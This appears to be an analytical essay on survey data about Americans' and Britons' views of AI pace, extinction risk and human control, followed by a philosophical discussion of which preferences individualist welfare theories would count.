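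Still, people's expectations about AI were about as stable as their reports of how often they used it, which describe actual behavior. They also seem more stable than the political opinions Converse studied. Thirteen in twenty of his respondents took the same side in both interviews, which works out to a correlation of about 0.3, though his interviews were two years apart.

Some of the instability in attitudes toward data centers was real change. The share of Americans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and the increase was just as large among people interviewed twice. YouGov found 60% opposed at the start of June, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one panel. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative barely changed over the same period.

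Neither question mentions human control or extinction, and people answer the one about AI's impact with a prediction, which they can revise without wanting anything different. No one seems to have published a survey in which the same people answered the same question about extinction or human control months apart. Converse found that answers were less stable on subjects remote from people's lives, which suggests that the figure for views on extinction would be below 0.64. But views on a nearby data center were the least stable of the four, even though that subject is close to people's lives.

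If researchers asked the same people about human control twice, they would also do better to report how many gave the same answer both times than to report the correlation. When nearly everyone agrees, a few people switching answers lowers the correlation a lot. Suppose 80% of people call human control "very important" in each interview, but 10% of the sample switch away from that answer and another 10% switch to it. Then 80% have given the same answer twice, yet the correlation is only about 0.38.

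### Is AI moving too fast?

Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI several times in 2026, and each time most Americans have said it is too fast. The earliest figure below comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the latest comes from the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
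| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | about 25% | 8% |

The first and last figures are almost identical, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. Of those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" (63/84). The same calculation gives 74% for YouGov's second poll and 66% for AP-NORC, where almost everyone gave an opinion. So opinion may have softened between the winter and the autumn, and differences in the polls' formats may have hidden the change. Or people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right, in which case opinion did not change.

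YouGov's figure fell six points in three weeks. YouGov describes the two questions only as "similar", and a change in wording, perhaps along with chance differences in who answered, is a better explanation than a large shift in public opinion in May.

These answers are also hard to compare over time because the pace of AI progress changes. AI advanced a good deal between February and September, so a person with a fixed idea of the right speed had more reason to say "too fast" in the autumn. If the share who said so really stayed level, some people may have been getting used to faster progress.

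### Worry about extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, 43% of 1,989 adults were (YouGov, 2023). The figure had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. It was 37% in March 2025 and back to 43% that June (YouGov, 2025).

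The ten-point fall is too large to be chance. The rise in 2025 is less certain, because the June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points and the March poll also had sampling error. The closest figure for 2026 is in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, which reports that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI.

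None of this shows that people came to care more or less about humanity's survival. People may instead have found the danger less believable in 2024 and more believable in 2025. Many may have no opinion about the danger. In a YouGov poll of 29 May–1 June 2026, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built superintelligence, 50% disagreed, and more than a quarter did neither.

Answers to broader questions about AI also show no steady trend. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% recorded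 in 2023.

The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. If they make up about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen by about four points for the total to stay the same. Expectations about work are also still shifting. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

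The longest survey series related to human control over AI comes from Europe. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 91% of Europeans in 2012 and 89% in 2014 thought robots required careful management. In the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 84% thought AI in the workplace required careful management. The later question was about protecting privacy and ensuring transparency, so the small decline may not reflect a change in attitudes. Agreement was high in all three years, which is unsurprising because hardly anyone would oppose careful management.

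### Confidence in AI changed sides

The national figure can stay the same while opinions within each party change a lot. The Rutgers researchers asked Americans in late 2024 and again in summer 2026 whether they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Overall, 46% said they did both times, but the share fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

The two surveys used different samples, so they can't show who changed their answers. If few people changed party, at least 12% of Democrats lost confidence and at least 11% of Republicans gained it. The true figures may be higher, because shifts against a party's trend would have cancelled out some of the shifts with it.

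The most likely explanation is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. People asked whether AI will serve the public may think about who runs the government, or which politicians the heads of AI companies seem to support. Their answers can then reverse even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

Opinions on policy are much less partisan. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and Labow reports that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. This similarity suggests that support for human control would survive a change of government, but doesn't prove it, because AP-NORC's result comes from one poll taken under one president. The parties already differ on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is developing too quickly.

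### Changing the words

The phrase a survey uses for the end of humanity seems to have little effect on how likely people think it is. In the 2018 survey from *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, some participants estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that they would "be wiped out". Earlier researchers had used one phrase or the other and got different results, which the wording might have explained, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

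This rules out a large effect but not a modest one. People's estimates for the next 100 years averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so with about 200 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of four or five percentage points. The test also measured only how likely people thought extinction was. "Wiped out" sounds more violent than "go extinct", so the wording could still affect how bad people think the event would be.

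*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. In the experiment, 815 Americans with no background in computer science read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read about language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. The researchers wrote two versions of each text, one in human terms and one without them. For example, one version said that scientists don't know how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

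Participants rated their agreement with three statements about humans losing control to AI before reading, and with three different ones afterwards. Across both technologies, the results were about seven times as likely if human-like language had no effect as they would be if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. The results for language models alone were inconclusive.

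### Changing what people read about

Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people three articles about the dangers of AI. After reading them, the group had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. A comparison of their answers about loss of control before and after reading was inconclusive.

That comparison probably hides an effect, because the later statements were harder to agree with. The earlier ones included the claim that AI can influence people's opinions, which few would deny, while the later ones included the claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, so it is more useful to compare how far it fell in each.

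| What participants read | Change in agreement that humans may lose control (5-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Warnings about AI | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 |

Agreement fell least among people who had read the warnings. It fell about 0.2 points more among those who read about language models, which is probably not due to chance, and nearly 0.6 points more among those who read about recommendation systems, which almost certainly isn't. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the warnings probably made people more inclined to think that humans could lose control.

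The subject also mattered more than the style, even in the neutral texts. People who read about language models stayed almost 0.4 points more worried about control than people who read about recommendation systems. One reason may be that readers agreed with what they had just read. The articles on language models explained that nobody fully understands how they work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands.

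These statements measure whether people expect to lose control, not whether they would mind. But pollsters often treat such expectations as a sign of support for human control, and reading a few pages was enough to change them.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. He then discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with the moderator, Greg Kestin, who raised objections. Soares also took questions. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

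When people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, 61% chose the same range both times, out of seven options. The average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median answer moved up by just one range.

People who knew less about the subject raised their estimates more often. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard "a great deal", 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. A survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is consistent with this. Reading texts about AI safety raised their concern only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance.

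Most of the public is presumably closer to the newcomers than to the experts, so public estimates of the danger could change quickly if many people heard the arguments, and change back just as quickly if they then heard good arguments against it.

But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt they ought to raise their estimates after listening to the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The poll had no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again later.

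Their estimates also changed more than their priorities. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only to 96%, because nearly everyone already agreed, but the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%. People who come to think extinction is more likely have reason to give preventing it higher priority, even if they care about humanity's survival no more than before.

### Do reasons change people's priorities?

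Coleman and colleagues tried two exercises, asking people first about a disaster in one city and teaching people to multiply probabilities by stakes. Neither changed how much priority people gave to preventing extinction. The researchers suggest that these priorities may be "relatively fixed".

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Without the city question, 75% of people would put preventing extinction first only if extinction were more likely than they thought it was. The figure was 63% among those who answered the city question. So the question gave only about 12 people in 100 a new reason, by their own standards, to put preventing extinction first. If each of them had raised its priority by a full point on the seven-point scale, the group's average would have risen by 0.12. The average was 0.10 higher, with a margin of error of nearly 0.2, so the result is consistent with all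 of those people changing their minds or none of them.

The training has a similar problem. It raised the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate from 61% to 77%, so if anything their priorities should have gone down. A one-point drop among the extra 16% would have lowered the average by only 0.16, again too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Coleman and colleagues also mention that participants may not have known how to apply the training to extinction, even though 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. Alternatively, participants may already have been reasoning in roughly that way.

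Both experiments rule out a large change across the whole group. But an average can stay the same either because people have firm views that a short exercise won't change, or because they choose answers more or less at random and don't use the reasons in the exercise.

These views do not seem very firm. The researchers changed the wording and order of the questions between the two experiments, and the average priorities of the groups that received no training or prompting differed by 1.2 points, falling on opposite sides of neutral. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two surveys, so other factors may have contributed, but the gap is far larger than any effect the exercises could plausibly have had.

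### Why judgements of badness moved and priorities did not

The share of Schubert's British participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose by about 20 percentage points when they were given a short reminder about the long term. It may seem strange that people would change their minds so easily about how bad extinction is but not about how much priority to give to preventing it.

One reason is that priority depends on how likely an outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose someone thinks extinction has a 5% chance of happening and would rank it first if the chance were 30%. On the earlier calculation, she gives it about a sixth of the weight of society's worst present problem. If a reminder convinced her that extinction was twice as bad as she had thought, that would rise to about a third. She might then rate it slightly higher on a seven-point scale, but she would still rank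 it second.

Another difference is that Schubert's team reminded participants of a loss that many had probably overlooked, while Coleman's exercises gave them no new information about what extinction would destroy. No study appears to have given people Schubert's reminder and then asked about their priorities, so the reminder might change those too.

The questions also differ in how they record a change of view. Schubert's participants had to say which of two steps was worse, so a slight change of view could flip the answer of anyone who was close to undecided. Coleman's participants rated five separate issues on a scale, so a change of view on an issue showed up only if they moved at least one point.

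Familiarity with the issues probably matters most. Few people have ever compared Schubert's two steps, so a single new thought can decide their answer. But people have used hospitals, sent children to school and argued about crime for years. Coleman's participants weighed extinction against those issues, and their answers may have held steady largely because the exercises gave them no reason to change their views on healthcare and education.

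## Which of these preferences would an individualist view count?

Individualists agree that whether an outcome is good or bad depends only on people's preferences, but they disagree about which preferences count, so they can get very different totals from the same survey. For example, one might give full weight to a woman's wish that humanity still exist in a thousand years, while another might ignore it.

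Individualists disagree partly about what to add up. Some add up how well each person's life goes, so they count only desires that make a life better when fulfilled. Others add up the preferences themselves. A woman can admit that humanity's survival long after her death would do her no good, and still object if someone choosing between futures ignored her wish for it.

### Counting everything

The simplest rule is to count every final preference according to its strength, so that nobody has to judge whether other people want the right things. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended this rule even for vicious preferences. According to Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), Hare conceded that Nazis ought to get their wish to be rid of Jews if it were strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering, but thought it obvious that no real Nazi had so strong a wish. Chang answers that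 the wish needn't be strong if enough people share it. If each victim loses 1,000 units and each persecutor gains one, persecution is the better outcome under this rule once there are 1,001 persecutors for every victim.

By the same arithmetic, if most people really want humanity to outlast them, that preference would matter a great deal under this rule even if it were weak. Suppose five billion people want this, but only a ten-thousandth as strongly as they want to stay alive. Together, their wishes would count as much as 500,000 people's wish to live. The rule counts nearly all the preferences surveys have found, including wishes about who governs in two hundred years, but it also gives full weight to anyone's wish for humanity to end.

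### Counting only one's own life

Parfit thought it implausible that every fulfilled desire makes a person's life better. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, retells Parfit's example of a stranger on a train. Parfit learns that the stranger has what seems to be a fatal disease, and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. If every desire counts, the recovery improved Parfit's life. Parfit rejected this conclusion and counted only desires about one's own life.

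Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, proposed a similar restriction for a different reason. He imagined a father who kills himself and makes it look like an accident so that his life insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college. If the best outcome for someone is whatever he most wants once he knows the facts, then the father did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing. Overvold therefore counted a desire towards self-interest only if its fulfilment logically requires the person to exist when it happens. A wish to eat a good meal passes this test, but the father's wish for his sons to graduate doesn't, because they can graduate after he dies.

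A wish for humanity to exist in the year 2500 fails Overvold's test and presumably Parfit's too. The tests differ on a scientist's wish for her work to save lives after she dies. Parfit could count it because he thought that events after a person's death could fulfil desires about her own life, but Overvold could not. Both could count a job applicant's wish for a human interviewer, since she must exist to be interviewed. The tests therefore exclude most of the evidence about the distant future, but count people's wishes to survive AI, to keep their jobs and to have a say in decisions about themselves.

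The main objection is that people care deeply about things outside their own lives. Heathwood's example is a fan whose team wins. The win seems to be a good thing in the fan's life, even though the team could have won without him. In an earlier paper, *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011), Heathwood argued that Overvold's problem doesn't require any restriction. He would compare the father's two possible lives by how many desires are fulfilled or frustrated during each, and how strong those desires are, rather than by which life the father prefers. The father's short life contains far fewer fulfilled desires than the long one he gave up, so he made a real sacrifice.

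Surveys are poorly suited to this version of the theory because respondents compare whole futures, whereas Heathwood would need to know what they want over the course of their lives. A respondent might prefer a long future for humanity when asked, but rarely want it at other times.

### Leaving out how others fare

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in The New York Review of Books in February 1976 that law schools could favor black applicants. He also had to explain why excluding black applicants was unjust even if it satisfied more preferences overall, and he answered that some preferences shouldn't count. A *personal* preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while an *external* preference is about what other people should get.

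Dworkin imagined a community that can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and another 15 never swim but want the pool because they admire athletes. These preferences are equally strong, so the theatre wins 45 to 40 if only personal preferences count, but the pool wins 55 to 45 if external preferences count too. Dworkin called this double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's approval as well as from their own wishes. He thought it unfair for a person's chances to depend on how much others respect her or her way of life.

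The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the unfairness lies in leaving out the 15 admirers' preferences, because the community then undercounts them. Chang agrees that external preferences look like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" to summarise his argument rather than make it.

One reader pointed out that support for welfare programmes also depends on external preferences. Dworkin answered in The New York Review of Books that there is nothing wrong with having such preferences, and that liberals must have some. He thought a welfare programme could be justified by its fairness or by the personal preferences it satisfied, and that its popularity could help it pass without making it any better.

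A wish for people to exist in a thousand years looks like an external preference, so on Dworkin's rule it would not count even if everyone had it. Dworkin could still argue directly that humanity ought to continue, but a strict individualist can't, because she thinks only preferences make an outcome good. If she adopts Dworkin's rule, she loses her theory's largest reason to care about extinction in the distant future.

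But the double-counting objection doesn't fit this case well. The swimmers' own preferences are already in the total, while people who will never exist if humanity dies out have no preferences to include. If an individualist counts only the preferences of people alive now, their wish for others to come after them is counted once. The objection is stronger if she also counts the preferences that future people will have.

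Wishes about AI often combine personal and external preferences. Someone who says AI should never make the laws may want a say in how she is governed, or may have a view about how everyone should live. Dworkin recognised that the two can be too entangled for any practical test to separate. Pollsters could at least ask separate questions about control over people's own affairs and control over everyone else's.

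### Counting what people would want if they knew more

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences from her *true* ones. Her manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. Harsanyi counts only true preferences, because he thinks it absurd to say we have the same obligation to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. He still intends the standard to be the person's own preferences.

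This rule can remove preferences or add them. It would exclude a wish to stop AI that came entirely from a false rumour, or a wish for extinction that came from an overly gloomy forecast. It would also count the concern someone would have for humanity's future if she thought about it, even if she never has.

The main weakness of counting true preferences is that nobody can observe them. Harsanyi admits that we often lack reliable information about them. A survey can show only what people say after reading a paragraph or two, and whoever writes the paragraph decides which facts are relevant. Ng (1999) adds that even informed people can be irrational, for example by giving too little weight to future welfare, so he would discount informed preferences too. If a researcher corrects for that irrationality, it is hard to say that the result still represents what the respondent wants.

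### Counting only what people experience

The philosopher Richard Brandt once held that a person's welfare consists of what she would want if fully informed. He later accepted Overvold's criticism, and in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* he rejected the desire theory altogether. He argued that an event is good for someone to the extent that it gratifies her, provided it would still do so if she were fully informed. One of his reasons was that we don't think an event is worthwhile for a person who doesn't like it when it happens. Ng also excludes concern for others that doesn't affect one's own happiness, but he counts the pleasure of seeing or helping other people be happy.

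Under this rule, an extinction three hundred years from now could harm people alive today only through feelings such as dread. A convincing lie could prevent even that harm, though Brandt wouldn't count comfort that depended on the lie. The rule counts the apathy and despair that Scheffler expects in a last generation but not the wish that humanity should outlive us, so strictly speaking it is no longer a preference-based view.

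Harsanyi objects that people want more than feelings. When he gives a friend a present, he mainly wants to please the friend, and his own pleasure is at most a secondary aim. Similarly, someone who wants humanity to survive wouldn't count merely believing that it will as getting what she wants.

Brandt's other reason was that desire theories can't sensibly explain what is good for someone whose desires change. This matters for human control, because people might come to like being governed by AI. Heathwood's 2020 chapter discusses Parfit's example of someone who stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad he did, but would have been just as glad if he had gone to a party. Parfit concluded that we should judge each alternative by the preferences the person would have if it happened. On that approach, people's current opposition to AI rule wouldn't count against a future in which everyone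 was content with it.

Heathwood's example of a billionaire's offer points the other way. The billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will make you want them all. If you accepted, your desires would be better satisfied than they are now, but Heathwood suspects that few people with decent lives would even consider it. Many people might likewise refuse AI rule, even if they knew they would end up liking it. A poll of how many people object now can't show whether those objections matter more than how people would feel later.

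### Nineteen per cent or thirty-nine?

In the British data on extinction, the result depends heavily on which preferences count. Counting everyone in each group, 19% of those given no prompt found extinction uniquely bad (50 of 257), compared with 39% of those who read the reminder about the long term (97 of 248). An individualist would start from 19% if they count preferences as they are, but might start from 39% if they count informed preferences, because the participants who read the reminder had considered something that many others had probably overlooked. Schubert and colleagues lean towards the second approach because they doubt that the unprompted answers reflect people's "well-considered views".

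A bigger survey wouldn't settle which figure to use. If researchers repeated the experiment with a million people and got the same percentages, they would know precisely what people say with and without the reminder, and that at least 20 in every 100 answer differently because of it. They still wouldn't know which of those people's two answers to count. That depends on the philosophical question of whether what matters is what a person wants now or what she would want after reflection.

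Someone who chooses the informed rule needs more facts, because one reminder leaves people far from fully informed. She would want to know what people say after also thinking about the survivors' grief and the chance that civilisation never recovers. She would also have to know what the future will be like. In the British utopia group, 67% (165 of 248) found extinction uniquely bad. That figure may be a better starting point than 39% if humanity is heading for such a future, but even 19% could be too high if the future will be miserable.

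The other rules make both figures largely irrelevant. Suppose all that counts is each person's wish to stay alive. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people gives everyone an 80% chance of dying, and extinction raises it by another 20 points. The first step is then four times as bad as the second, however many participants say otherwise. (Parfit could add something to the second step for people whose work needs others to continue it.)

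| What counts | Wish for humanity to survive long after one's death | Wish for a human interviewer | Starting point in the British data (share of the whole group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference | Counts | Counts | 19% |
| Preferences about one's own life | Doesn't count | Counts | Neither figure |
| Personal preferences | Probably doesn't count | Counts | Neither figure |
| Informed preferences | Counts if it survives reflection | Counts if it survives reflection | Perhaps 39% |
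| Experience | Doesn't count | Counts only for how the interview feels | Neither figure |

Neither percentage measures how strongly people care, because participants only said which of two steps was worse. Suppose a woman gives the first step a badness of 1 and the second, the step to extinction, a badness of 2, while a man gives them 1,000 and 900. Only she finds extinction uniquely bad, but he cares 450 times as much about the step to extinction. An individualist who treated the 19% or the 39% as the amount of concern for humanity's future would count her and leave him out.

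Harsanyi suggests measuring intensity by the risks people take. If a man pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, he must want the prize at least 1,000 times as much as he wants to keep the $5, although it is only 200 times as much money. A researcher could similarly ask a woman to imagine that humanity will die out painlessly in three hundred years unless she takes a pill that might kill her. If she would accept a 1% chance of death but no more, she values humanity's survival about a hundredth as much as the rest of her own life. Her answer would still be hypothetical, but it would measure her concern against something else she values.

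Schubert and colleagues came closest to this with a question about government funding in their first American survey. Participants rated the importance of reducing the risk of extinction compared with areas such as education and health care, and their average was 5.43 on a scale where 4 meant equally important. But they didn't have to say how much they would cut from schools or hospitals. Coleman's participants later ranked extinction below both education and health care.

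### Problems that every rule shares

Even the 19% reflects moral judgements rather than personal preferences, because participants judged which difference was greater "in terms of badness". Harsanyi separates a person's *personal* preferences, which guide her everyday behaviour, from the *moral* preferences she has when she makes herself consider everyone's interests equally. Personal preferences needn't be selfish, and usually give extra weight to family and friends. Harsanyi's total includes only personal preferences, because a person's moral preferences are her view of what the total should be. On his approach, a wish for one's grandchildren to flourish counts, but an impartial judgement that extinction is uniquely bad does not, however well informed it is.

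In practice the two are hard to separate. Suppose a woman wants humanity to survive because she believes humanity has value in itself. An individualist thinks her belief is false, but she still has the wish. Chang describes two ways of treating such cases. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would count a taste for fairness like any other taste, even though they reject fairness as a moral principle. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that utilitarians should ignore distress that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. An individualist who followed Williams might have to ignore the woman's wish, and the same wish in many of the people who care most about humanity for its own sake.

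Researchers could at least ask about wants and moral judgements separately. Schubert and colleagues did this with the 71 people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk. They described a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but allows a full recovery, and a painless extinction. They asked which one participants would want to prevent, and then which one it would be morally right for government leaders to make less likely. Asking a sample of the public the same two questions would show how often people's wants differ from their moral judgements.

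Many people who call human control over AI very important probably want it because they think it will keep them safe. Only the fixed-outcome test, in which humans and AI are equally good at deciding, can identify those who want control for its own sake. The desire for safety counts under every rule, and it may count most under the own-life rules, which exclude so many of people's other wishes about the future. But it gives an individualist a reason to want AI to be safe, whoever is in charge.

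Some people are indifferent to extinction, and some would welcome it. Under any rule that counts preferences as they are, an indifferent person adds nothing to either side. The 21% to 27% of Coleman's respondents who called extinction neither good nor bad therefore reduce the total concern for humanity, but don't count against its survival. Some of them may instead have had mixed feelings, and we can't tell from their answers how those feelings balance. Those who called extinction good count against survival if they also want it to happen. In the American samples, about ten people said "bad" for every one who said "good". If these answers reflected preferences, the minority would have to care more than ten times as strongly on average to outweigh the majority.

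Individualists might also exclude some of this minority because of their motives. Harsanyi ignores preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are a person's true preferences. That would rule out someone who wants humanity to die out because he hates people, but not someone who wants it to die out to end the suffering that humans cause to animals. Dworkin's rule would exclude both, along with everyone who wants humanity to survive for the sake of others. Surveys haven't established these respondents' motives. The Oregon Research Institute project will ask people which protective policies they support and how preventing extinction compares with other global problems. Their answers should give a better idea of how they would act on their views.

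Finally, an individualist has to count everyone, but most of these surveys come from the United States and Britain, which have about 5% of the world's population. If two-thirds of people in those two countries want humanity to survive, and nothing were known about anyone else, the worldwide share could be anywhere from about 3% to 98%. The true range is surely much narrower. Similar answers from China give some reason to expect concern elsewhere, but they came from only 143 online volunteers. Nearly all these surveys also left out children, who have preferences too and will see more of the future than the adults who answered.
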